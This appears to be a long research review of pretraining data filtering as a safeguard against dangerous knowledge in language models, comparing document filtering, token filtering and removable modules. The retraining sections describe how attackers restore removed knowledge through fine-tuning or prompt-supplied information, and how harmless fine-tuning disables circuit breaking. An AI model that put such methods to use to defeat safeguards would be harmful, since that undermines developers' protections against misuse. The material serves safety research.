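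| Filter in both phases | Annealing documents removed | Average target knowledge | Drop per extra 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.66% | |
| Threshold 0.5 | 2.02% | 33.70% | 3.0 points |
| Threshold 0.0105 | 4.96% | 30.50% | 1.1 points |
| List alone | 9.36% | 29.90% | 0.1 points |

The mildest filter removed less than 1% of the pretraining documents but produced about 60% of the largest reduction. Lowering the threshold to 0.0105 produced most of the remaining reduction. Dropping the classifier nearly doubled the number of annealing documents removed but changed the average by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

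The 3.2-point gap between the two thresholds is probably real, because the model filtered at 0.5 scored higher than all four more strictly filtered models on both versions of the test. The team trained only one model at 0.5, though, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

If the gap is real, documents scoring between 0.0105 and 0.5 supplied about a third of the knowledge that the filter at 0.0105 removed. The classifier rated each of these documents more likely harmless than not. It may have misclassified many of them, for instance by missing a relevant passage in a long article. Or the ratings may be right, and ordinary virology and immunology help a model answer WMDP-Bio questions. A stricter threshold removes more of the intended target if many documents were misclassified, but otherwise it mostly removes knowledge of related subjects. Experts could find out which explanation is right by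 reading a sample of these documents, but the team reports no such check.

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much, because removing almost a tenth of the data did so little harm. The 0.5 model's results support their concern about filtering too little. A threshold of 0.5 is a natural default for a classifier, and a developer who used it here would have missed about 40% of the achievable reduction. The evidence that filtering too much is less of a problem is weaker, because filtering more strictly than 0.0105 had almost no measured benefit and the MMLU scores suggest it slightly reduced performance.

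The best threshold may lie between the two at which the team trained models. The team also does not report how many pretraining documents the filter removes at a threshold of 0.0105. The share must be between 0.94% and 8.42%, and with the exact figure a developer could tell whether the additional reduction requires removing a few million documents or tens of millions.

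## Medical text removed by document and by token

O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, so a long article could be lost because of one passage. Rathi and Radford tested filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to have measurable dangerous abilities. The models were meant to keep their knowledge of biology, a closely related subject. They compared token filtering with document filtering in one threshold sweep, and examined whether stricter thresholds are worthwhile as models grow in another.

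### Three ways to filter a sentence

Suppose an article about music contains the sentence "The pianist cancelled her tour because of an arterial thrombus in her left arm", and a token classifier gives high scores only to "arterial thrombus".

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | The whole article or none of it | Every word, if the article stays |
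| Loss masking | The full sentence | Every word except "arterial thrombus" |
| Token removal | The sentence with a blank marker in place of each flagged word | Every word except the hidden ones |

Loss masking ignores the model's errors on flagged tokens, so the model isn't trained to produce those tokens. But they remain in its context. When it learns to predict "in her left arm" from a context that includes "thrombus", it may also learn something about what a thrombus is. Token removal prevents this by also hiding the flagged tokens, which makes the remaining text less coherent.

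Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly according to the exams they planned to use as tests. Their definition covers diagnosis, treatment, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology, but leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy and health policy. Their filter, like the biothreat word list of O'Brien and colleagues, is therefore unusually well matched to its tests.

Labels for individual tokens are much harder to get than labels for documents. The team produced the token labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. Other language models described the features and picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a quality check. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these features, or if it activates one and is next to a token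 already counted as medical. The second rule helps label a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just the last word.

Running this tool on an entire corpus would cost too much, so the team used its labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each token. The token classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text. A document classifier built on the same model reached 0.941, but it had an easier task and different labels, so the scores don't show which is the better filter.

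### The sweep at 521 million parameters

The team set thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens and trained 521-million-parameter models on the filtered text. They plotted each model's loss on medical articles against its loss on biology articles. A good filter gives a high medical loss and a low biology loss. For any given medical loss, models trained with token filtering had a lower biology loss than those trained with document filtering.

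The likely reason is that medical text is scattered through the corpus. Only about 23% of the documents contain no medical tokens, and 37% are more than one tenth medical. At its usual threshold, the document classifier flags 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those documents are medical. The filter deletes about as much non-medical text as medical text, and short medical passages remain in the documents it keeps. Catching those passages takes a lower threshold, which also deletes more documents that are mostly non-medical. A token filter can delete the passages and keep the rest of each document.

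The comparison may favor token filtering somewhat, because the labelling method used to train the token classifier also produced the estimate that half the deleted text is harmless. The test articles partly depend on that method too.

Glarou and Jaggi provide a partial check from outside the team. At each of four model sizes, they trained one model with document filtering and one with token removal. The document filter removed 20% of tokens, and the token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to exam questions, compared with an unfiltered model.

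| Parameters | Medicine: document filter | Medicine: token filter | Biology: document filter | Biology: token filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 |

Token filtering damaged medical knowledge far more than document filtering did, often while removing less text, but it increased the damage to biology by nearly the same factor. At 521 million parameters, for example, the medical effect was 1.9 times as large as under document filtering and the biology effect was 1.8 times as large. This confirms that token filtering is stronger, but not that it is more selective. To test selectivity, the team would have needed a stricter document filter that reached the same medical loss as token filtering.

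### Slowdown from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters

For their scaling experiment, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold that maximized each classifier's F1 score and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest models, the compute slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

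The slowdowns, 30-fold for document filtering and 7,000-fold for token removal, exaggerate the difference in knowledge. Loss follows a power law in compute, so the logarithm of the slowdown is proportional to the logarithm of the relative increase in loss. The natural logarithms of 7,000 and 30 are 8.9 and 3.4, so on a logarithmic scale token removal raised medical loss about 2.6 times as much as document filtering did.

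The larger figure is also uncertain because it relies on extending the fitted line to an unfiltered model with about an eighth of the compute of the smallest one the team trained. Loss can also overstate how much medical knowledge a model lacks if it was never trained to produce medical words, and Rathi and Radford describe no correction for this like the one Shilov and colleagues applied.

The trend with size is better supported than the exact figure. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger filtered models also fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects. The team suggests that a small unfiltered model mostly learns general features of language, which a filtered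 model can learn from other documents, and that a larger model gets more of its advantage from subject-specific facts, which the filter removes.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger filtered models still did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones, even as the slowdown grew. Filtered models improved more slowly with size than unfiltered models did.

The benefit also depends on when filtering begins. Rathi and Radford trained models on unfiltered text before switching to loss masking partway through. Delaying the switch by 40% of training made filtering about ten times less effective, measured by slowdown. O'Brien and colleagues left open whether a developer could save effort by filtering only the annealing phase. For medicine at least, this would probably lose most of the effect.

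### Exams and free-form answers

The 1.8-billion-parameter models were large enough to test on exam questions. After brief training on 122,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources, all the filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which imitates the American licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and the medical questions in MMLU. It also slightly lowered biology scores, but scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall noticeably. Results on the cloze versions were much the same.

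Rathi and Radford also trained the models to chat and asked them common health questions from HealthSearchQA. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made the answers about ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent. A figure caption gives up to 20 times for correctness and three times for relevance and coherence. Document filtering had a milder effect.

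The judge applied a low standard. An answer counted as correct if its statements were true, even if they didn't address the question, and as coherent if it read like normal English. So the models trained with token filtering had lost some of their medical knowledge and some of their ability to write ordinary sentences about medicine. They followed everyday instructions about as well as the unfiltered model.

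The paper prints answers to five randomly chosen questions, which illustrate what the scores mean. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The model trained with document filtering also named food but listed the wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking named bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new cell. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models started comparing temperatures as if "cold" referred to the weather.

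### Errors in the labels

A real filter for dangerous text may have a much worse classifier than this one. To see how much that matters, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped a share of the best token classifier's decisions, so that some medical tokens got through and some harmless ones were filtered out. The classifier already disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its decisions would raise that to about 19%.

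The slowdown fell steeply with the first additional errors and then levelled off. Improving a good classifier may therefore help more than improving a poor one by the same amount. In another experiment, the team set several classifiers of different quality to remove exactly 20% of tokens each, and the better classifiers still gave a better trade-off between medical and non-medical loss.

Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of text, so their errors are not random. A filter that misses 5% of medical tokens at random leaves isolated words in otherwise censored passages. If it instead misses every article on one rare disease, a model can learn about that disease thoroughly while its average medical loss barely changes.

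Coarse labels harmed the filter less than random labelling errors did. The team labelled whole sentences or documents as medical, gave every token in them the same label, and trained token classifiers on these labels. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than the original filter, though the gap widened as models grew. A developer without a sparse autoencoder for the target subject could therefore still build a useful token filter.

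### Stricter thresholds and larger models

Rathi and Radford argue that a strict threshold and a large model can make up for a poor classifier. A very low threshold removes nearly all the target text and much of the harmless text. Large models need fewer examples to learn a subject, so they can recover most harmless knowledge from what is left. For example, a hypothetical filter might remove 99% of medical text and 60% of everything else. Losing that much harmless text would badly hurt a small model, but a large one might manage with the remaining 40%.

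They tested this with a second sweep, using loss masking at several thresholds on models of up to 521 million parameters. Among models trained with stricter filters, the larger ones came closer to the desired combination of high medical loss and low non-medical loss. But stricter filtering raised non-medical loss at every size, so a developer would have to accept a weaker model or train for longer.

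This sweep supports only part of the argument, because it used the team's best classifier at every threshold. It shows that a good classifier can benefit from a stricter threshold. The team did not test a poor classifier at strict thresholds, and that could fail if the classifier gives some target text very low scores. Lowering the threshold enough to remove that text would also delete a great deal of harmless text.

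*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that making a filter stricter has more effect in larger models. The study trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of proteins. Its narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and its broadest removed all viral proteins and close relatives. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of sequences and raised loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while the broadest removed 4.8% and raised it by 0.161. This gap between the two filters was wider in larger models. Loss on other proteins stayed within 0.006 of the unfiltered model's.

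That filter had two advantages over any filter for web text. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the labels were far more reliable than a text classifier's scores. The models also evidently learned little about other proteins from viral ones, whereas medicine and biology share much of their content. The study found diminishing returns from broader filtering, with the broadest filter removing 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest for 1.6 times the effect.

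The drawbacks of strict filtering may not shrink with scale, either. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites anecdotal evidence that looser quality filters work better with larger training budgets, because a developer with plenty of compute runs short of text first. The models in the sweep by Rathi and Radford were too small to face this shortage.

### What slips through

If large models can learn harmless subjects from the little text that remains after filtering, they might learn the target subject the same way. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering could become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, as very capable models learn from the few examples the filter missed. They recommend testing models larger than 7 billion parameters.

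The amount of medical text that the filter misses also grows with the corpus. Suppose a tenth of the text is medical and the filter misses 1% of it. A model with 521 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, would see about 10 million medical tokens, while a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would see 15 billion. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change a model's behavior. Attackers needed roughly the same number of planted examples as models grew, which suggests that larger models need more accurate filters for the same protection.

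Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured the effect of missed examples directly. They trained models on records of chess games and ignored the loss on some of the moves that players made to escape check. This is loss masking with a known error rate. If the filter misses a share *f* of these moves, the model's odds of choosing a legal escape are:

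odds = *f* × (odds of an unfiltered model) + (1 − *f*) × (odds of a perfectly filtered model)

All three models in the formula have the same general ability, measured by their loss on the other moves. With no fitted parameters, the formula closely predicted the results of 15 chess models with 9.7 million parameters.

Even a perfectly filtered model learned something from ordinary moves about how to escape check. Its odds were about 13% of the unfiltered model's early in training and fell to about 1.5% as both models improved, because the unfiltered model improved much faster. Putting these two values into the formula shows the effect of missed examples. The table gives the filtered model's odds as a percentage of the unfiltered model's.

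| Share of target moves missed | Weaker models (general loss 2.8) | Stronger models (general loss 1.85) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 30% | 39% | 31% |

With weaker models, a filter that misses 1% of the target is almost as good as a perfect one, but with stronger models it leaves the odds more than 50% higher than a perfect filter would. A filter that misses 10% can never push the relative odds below 10%, however good the models become. On this account, filtering becomes more effective as models improve, until the missed examples set a limit that depends on the filter's recall. This would explain why Rathi and Radford found filtering so sensitive to small errors in the labels.

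The formula predicts a levelling off, not the reversal they worry about. Consistent with this, the delay from keeping 10% of the target moves hardly changed between 9.7 million and 3 billion parameters. However, Marosi and Antal chose the missed moves at random, and escaping check is a narrow skill. The formula was much less accurate for skills in most of the other areas they studied, unless they fitted it to the data. A model far larger than 3 billion parameters might also use the missed examples in ways these models could not.

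### Refusing questions about missing knowledge

The answers about botulism show that a model without medical knowledge can give confident and false advice, so a developer would still want a filtered model to refuse medical questions. In the toxicity studies, models trained on less abusive text were worse at recognizing it, so a model with less medical knowledge might also be worse at recognizing medical questions.

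Rathi and Radford trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse questions from HealthSearchQA and to answer ordinary instructions normally, then tested it on new examples of both. They repeated the refusal training three times.

- The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary instructions.
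- The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and also handled ordinary instructions normally.
- The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

The team's explanation for the difference from toxicity is that abuse usually consists of familiar words in a hostile context, so a model has to understand the context to identify it. Medical questions, by contrast, contain words that a filtered model has rarely or never learned to use, and it can learn to refuse when they appear. This explanation also fits the strong result for token removal. That model had seen a blank marker in place of most medical words, so the words probably stood out more than they did for a model that had read them under loss masking.

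A further experiment supports this explanation. The team trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models. The classifiers separated medical text from other text about as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but token filtering made it much harder for them to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse medicine as a whole, but probably not to discuss some medical topics and refuse others.

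The poor result for document filtering is less certain. When the team trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the model trained with document filtering refused few ordinary instructions and was only slightly worse than the unfiltered model. The test also has no separate set of biology questions. A model that refuses any question containing unfamiliar scientific words might refuse many harmless questions close to the target. For a biothreat filter, those refusals matter more than refusals of cooking or travel questions.

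### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter has to keep or remove each piece of text, including the uncertain cases. Shilov and colleagues avoid this choice by training on all the text and confining the target knowledge to a small part of the network, which they then delete. For their Wikipedia model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology. Training treats three kinds of text differently:

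- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved weights.
- Articles in a set of trusted harmless examples pass through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other articles train the whole network.

After training, the team sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates missed labels because the reserved weights soon specialize in the target, so unlabelled target text mostly updates them too. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, after the deletion, a model whose training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. The share that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

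On Wikipedia, the team compared the method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model with deleted weights had a higher biology loss than either filtered model. Its loss on the three related subjects was between theirs, so it kept more of this knowledge than the strictly filtered model did. Its loss on general topics was slightly higher, equivalent to wasting about 5% of the training compute. When labels are perfect, filtering is still the standard the method tries to match.

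Roland and colleagues, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared weights only half the time. Deleting a module removed its subject about as effectively as filtering did, and left the model about as resistant to retraining.

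One training run therefore gives 16 combinations of subjects, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each combination. A company could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else, or delete it before publishing the weights.

GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half the training data had its labels hidden. The filter treated all unlabelled text as harmless, and the resulting model predicted restricted text as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training. GRAM with its modules deleted predicted it only as well as an unfiltered model does after 60%. But the labels were hidden at random, and Roland and colleagues list errors that follow a pattern as an open question. The label-noise experiment on medicine didn't test such errors either.

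Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents the results as preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or removable modules to separate.

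## How much retraining restores the removed knowledge

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so a developer who filters such a model's training data needs to know how much retraining would restore the missing knowledge. A model is tamper resistant if restoring that knowledge takes a lot of training on target text. O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of retraining, while Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 million tokens to bring a filtered model level with an unfiltered one. The two teams define recovery differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither result shows how tamper resistance depends on the strictness of the filter.

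### Retraining on biothreat papers

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the hazardous-biology papers that had supplied their keyword list. Each run went through the papers twice, using about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, and the team averaged four runs per model. A run took about 17 hours on two processors, roughly 0.2% of the processor time needed to pretrain the model.

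Retraining raised the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions, but they stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The paper plots the curves for the strong and weak filters but gives no numbers for the final scores, the remaining gap, or any difference between the two filters.

The retraining texts include the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, so the models were trained twice on the source of many answers and still did not catch up. The retraining also ran longer than in any of the ten earlier studies the paper lists, none of which exceeded 3,000 steps. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps.

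The team concedes that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. The team expects good training text to be harder to get, and notes that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Text on real weapons might cost more, because fewer people could write or select it. But nobody has measured how an attacker's results depend on the quality of the text, so this argument about costs is untested.

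### Harmless retraining and circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, lowered biothreat scores about as much as filtering did. But when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on the biothreat papers, they found filtering more than ten times as resistant as the post-training safeguards.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of the biothreat papers quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Companies often train open models further on their own documents, so a company could disable circuit breaking by accident, and an attacker could do it without any biothreat papers.

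This is likely because circuit breaking only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the model, so almost any further training can restore access. A filtered model has much less of that knowledge to recover.

This advantage does not seem to extend to behavior. The team also attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another group, one of which was pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of training on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples. Like toxic writing, complying with a harmful request takes little specialized knowledge that a filter could remove.

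### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker can also skip the retraining and put the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biothreat papers. They asked the models each question with and without its abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract, because the safeguard interferes with using information about the subject in the prompt as well as recalling it from training.

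Combining the two methods defends against more attacks than either does alone, but no model in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract.

The test is easy for the attacker because the team asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract at hand. A good score therefore shows only that a filtered model can find a fact in a paragraph. Working through many papers to plan an experiment is much harder, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model without chat training could not do it with or without a filter. The result matters more for larger models that can search the web and act on what they find.

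Some critics argue that filtering is redundant because a developer needs a safeguard to stop a model from misusing information it looks up, and the same safeguard would stop it from misusing what it learned in training. This is a reasonable argument against relying on filters in a closed model, whose developer can monitor every conversation, but it is weaker for open-weight models, which the developer can't monitor.

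The team thinks the same limitation could be useful for closed models. A company could filter sensitive biology out of a model and then give vetted scientists access to a database containing it, so that the model could use the information only for them.

### Retraining on medical articles

Rathi and Radford took models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove medical text and trained each one on PubMed articles until it predicted unseen medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They counted the tokens this took, using the learning rate that reached that point fastest for each model.

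RMU, an unlearning method from the team behind WMDP-Bio, pushes a model's internal activity on target text toward a random pattern. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the removed knowledge took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

Before retraining, RMU looked much stronger than token removal. Its loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with token removal, but most of this advantage disappeared within a couple of retraining steps. A model's loss before retraining is therefore a poor guide to how long the removal will last.

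Size worked against every method. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining, though RMU lost ground fastest.

Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar test and published the token counts. Their strict document filter removed 20% of tokens. On labelled test documents, it caught 99% of the medical ones, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. The threshold with the best F1 score would have missed 15% of the medical documents.

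The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on unseen PubMed articles. The last two columns combine the document filter with a second method, either RMU after pretraining or active suppression during it.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter + RMU | Document filter + suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
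| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Each retraining step used about 0.04 million tokens, so two or three steps were enough to overcome the document filter at any size. The smaller differences in the table amount to about one step. Each figure is an average over three retraining runs, but the team pretrained each model only once, so the document-filter column does not reliably show a trend. The rise for token filtering at the largest size is also hard to interpret, because the team raised that filter's rate from 15% to 20% at that size.

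Both medical studies found that token filtering resists retraining better than document filtering, but their estimates of the advantage differ. At 1.8 billion parameters, the ratios from Rathi and Radford imply a factor of almost 9. At one billion, Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about 2. The teams used different classifiers and different optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training. The choice of optimizer alone can change the measured resistance. When Glarou and Jaggi pretrained and retrained their smallest model with the optimizer from the earlier study, the number of tokens needed to overcome the document filter roughly doubled, from 0.13 million to 0.27 million.

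RMU did worse than document filtering in one study but slightly better in Glarou and Jaggi's, because they applied it to a model they had already filtered. Even then, it increased the retraining needed by no more than about 50%.

### Suppression during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi studied whether a developer could use some of the text that a filter discards to make the model harder to retrain. Their method, DETER, trains normally on the filtered corpus, but after every 50 steps it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. These documents come from the most medical 5% of the corpus, and the extra steps add about 2% to the training computation.

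At one billion parameters, reversed training during pretraining raised the amount of retraining needed to restore the removed knowledge from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens, or about 20-fold. At 113 million parameters, the increase was only threefold. Applying the same reversed training to a finished 521-million-parameter model increased the retraining needed by a factor of only 1.06, so the timing matters a great deal.

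Suppression weakened the models' knowledge of subjects close to the removed one. In the largest model, it raised the loss on the answers to biology exam questions by 0.59 compared with the unfiltered model, while the document filter alone raised it by 0.44. Loss on general web text barely changed. When suppression was increased beyond a certain strength, general ability fell quickly and tamper resistance hardly improved.

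As with RMU, a larger initial rise in loss did not make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In one variant, the team let normal training and suppression share the optimizer's running averages, and the smallest model's loss on PubMed rose by 11 instead of 0.5. Overcoming the filter still took almost exactly as much retraining in both versions, because the extra loss vanished in the first few steps.

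O'Brien and colleagues had tried another way to go beyond filtering, with less success. They added rewritten biothreat papers full of false statements to the annealing data. During retraining, the models learned the real material slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false papers often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they taught the subject's vocabulary, which made guessing easier.

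Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest DETER model. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered model's loss within the attacker's budget.

### Why one study reports 305 million tokens and another 0.10 million

The first figure is how much retraining the researchers had done when they stopped, with the filtered models still behind, while the second is how much it took for a model to catch up.

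| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Removed subject | Biothreats | Medicine |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 1.03 billion parameters, about 20 billion tokens |
| What counts as recovery | The unfiltered model's accuracy on biothreat questions | The unfiltered model's loss on medical articles |
| Result of retraining | Still behind after 305 million tokens | Level after 0.10 million tokens |

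Glarou and Jaggi have direct evidence that the definition of recovery matters most. When each filtered model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed articles, they also measured its loss on the correct answers to medical questions. The figures below show how far this loss was above the unfiltered model's, for models with 521 million parameters.

| Method | Loss on answers before retraining | Loss on answers when PubMed loss matched |
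|---|---|---|
| Document filter | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filter | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| Document filter + RMU | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Document filter + suppression | +5.33 | +2.32 |

The model with the document filter had fully recovered on the first measure, but on the second it had not recovered at all and was slightly worse. The same happened at the two smaller model sizes with reported results. Testing only the answers would have made this model look resistant to retraining.

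This is probably because loss on articles also reflects familiarity with their style and vocabulary, which a model can learn in a few steps of training. The increase to reverse was also small. In the largest model, document filtering had raised the loss on PubMed by only 0.21, compared with 1.27 on the answers to medical questions. In addition, the unfiltered model had no extra training on PubMed, so a filtered model could match its loss by becoming familiar with the format while still knowing less medicine. Retraining the unfiltered model on the same articles would show how much of the recovery comes from this familiarity.

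Model size is a less likely explanation. The retraining needed to overcome document filtering stayed nearly constant between 113 million and one billion parameters, which gives no reason to expect a 3,000-fold increase by 6.9 billion. The retraining budgets were also similar as a share of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi continued some runs to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or 16 million tokens for the largest model, and 305 million tokens is about 0.06% of the pretraining of the biothreat models. At the end of these longer runs, the model with suppression still did worse on medical answers than the one with only a document filter, but no worse than the one with a token filter.

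Biothreat questions test rare facts, which may take longer to relearn than common medical ones. The biothreat models might match an unfiltered model's loss on biology papers within a few training steps, but O'Brien and colleagues did not report that loss. They released their models, so other researchers could test both conjectures.

### Whether missing knowledge causes the resistance

A critique, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), questions whether filtering was responsible for the resistance to 305 million tokens of retraining. It reports that changing the unfiltered model's parameterization, which takes little compute, reproduces the apparent resistance of the strongly filtered model.

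A model's parameterization is how its weights encode what it computes. In a simple network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave every output unchanged. But a training step of the same size then has a different effect, so the network may learn faster or slower even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Two models from separate pretraining runs could differ in this way by chance.

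The objection has some merit because O'Brien and colleagues describe a single learning rate for all their retraining runs, and a rate that suits the unfiltered model may be too low for a filtered one. Both medical studies searched for the learning rate that retrained each model fastest, which should remove at least part of this problem. Both found much less resistance to retraining in absolute terms.

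*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* also proves, with an artificial example, that ignorance alone doesn't ensure resistance to retraining. Leaving a dataset out of training can guarantee that the model's weights contain no information about it. This does not limit the model's knowledge of related subjects, or how quickly it could learn the omitted one. The example is a model that meets the guarantee perfectly and still recovers the missing ability in one training step, though real filtered models may behave differently.

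According to the critique, filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once parameterization is taken into account. That would not change the filtered models' lower scores before retraining, and it is hard to see how it would explain why retraining on harmless data restored the knowledge after circuit breaking but not after filtering. It would cast doubt on the claim that a filtered model learns the subject unusually slowly when someone deliberately trains it on that subject.

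### How little of this varies strictness

None of these experiments measured tamper resistance across a range of thresholds. O'Brien and colleagues retrained models made with their strong and weak filters, but those models had nearly the same scores before retraining. They do not list the model filtered at the milder threshold of 0.5 among those they tested. Rathi and Radford set each filter at the threshold with the best F1 score and did not vary it for the retraining test.

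Glarou and Jaggi come closest to measuring how resistance to retraining changes with the filtering rate. They trained 113-million-parameter models with token filters that hid 9.2%, 15%, 20% and 50% of all tokens, then retrained each model, but only once. The 9.2% filter had the best F1 score. They use the results to compare token filtering with suppression and don't discuss the effect of the rate on resistance. They kept their document filter at 20% throughout.

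Developers therefore have no good evidence on whether a stricter filter makes a model more resistant to retraining. It might, since a model trained on less text about a subject has more to relearn. But a strict threshold doesn't guarantee resistance, because the effect of the document filter with 99% recall lasted only about three steps of retraining, measured by PubMed loss.

### O'Brien's later doubts

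Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work on *Deep Ignorance*, has since become more critical of relying on it. In autumn 2026 he wrote publicly that filtering alone cannot make an open-weight model safe, because attackers can retrain the model or put the removed information in its prompt. His paper reports both weaknesses, but he now worries that it presented filtering too favorably and that companies are treating filters as a robust solution. He expects strict filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable.

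O'Brien also withdrew one of the paper's arguments. A footnote had played down attacks that use search tools, because a person with the same tool could find the information without the model. He now thinks this reflected the chatbots of 2025. He points out that he can write code himself but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock, so access to information is only part of what a capable model offers. He wants open-weight developers to invest heavily in methods that stop a model from learning a dangerous subject or reasoning about it in context, and he considers the science far from ready.

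Some replies questioned whether the problem O'Brien described exists. One commenter had seen little about data filtering from open-model developers and asked which companies he meant. Another argued that companies that use filtering for publicity mostly release weak models, so it hardly matters whether the filters work. O'Brien replied by citing Moonshot, a Chinese developer that had said it filtered the data for a new, highly capable Kimi model. The commenter agreed that the model was significant but expected the version with public weights to be much less so.

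A third commenter had grown more optimistic about filtering. The discussion also cited Sarah Edwards, a British member of parliament, who asked at a hearing in October 2026 why models for specific public-sector tasks need to train on everything. For such a narrow model, a developer could use a much stricter filter than any in these studies, because losing most of biology or medicine would do it little harm. But a user with the weights and suitable text could still try to teach the model what the filter had removed.
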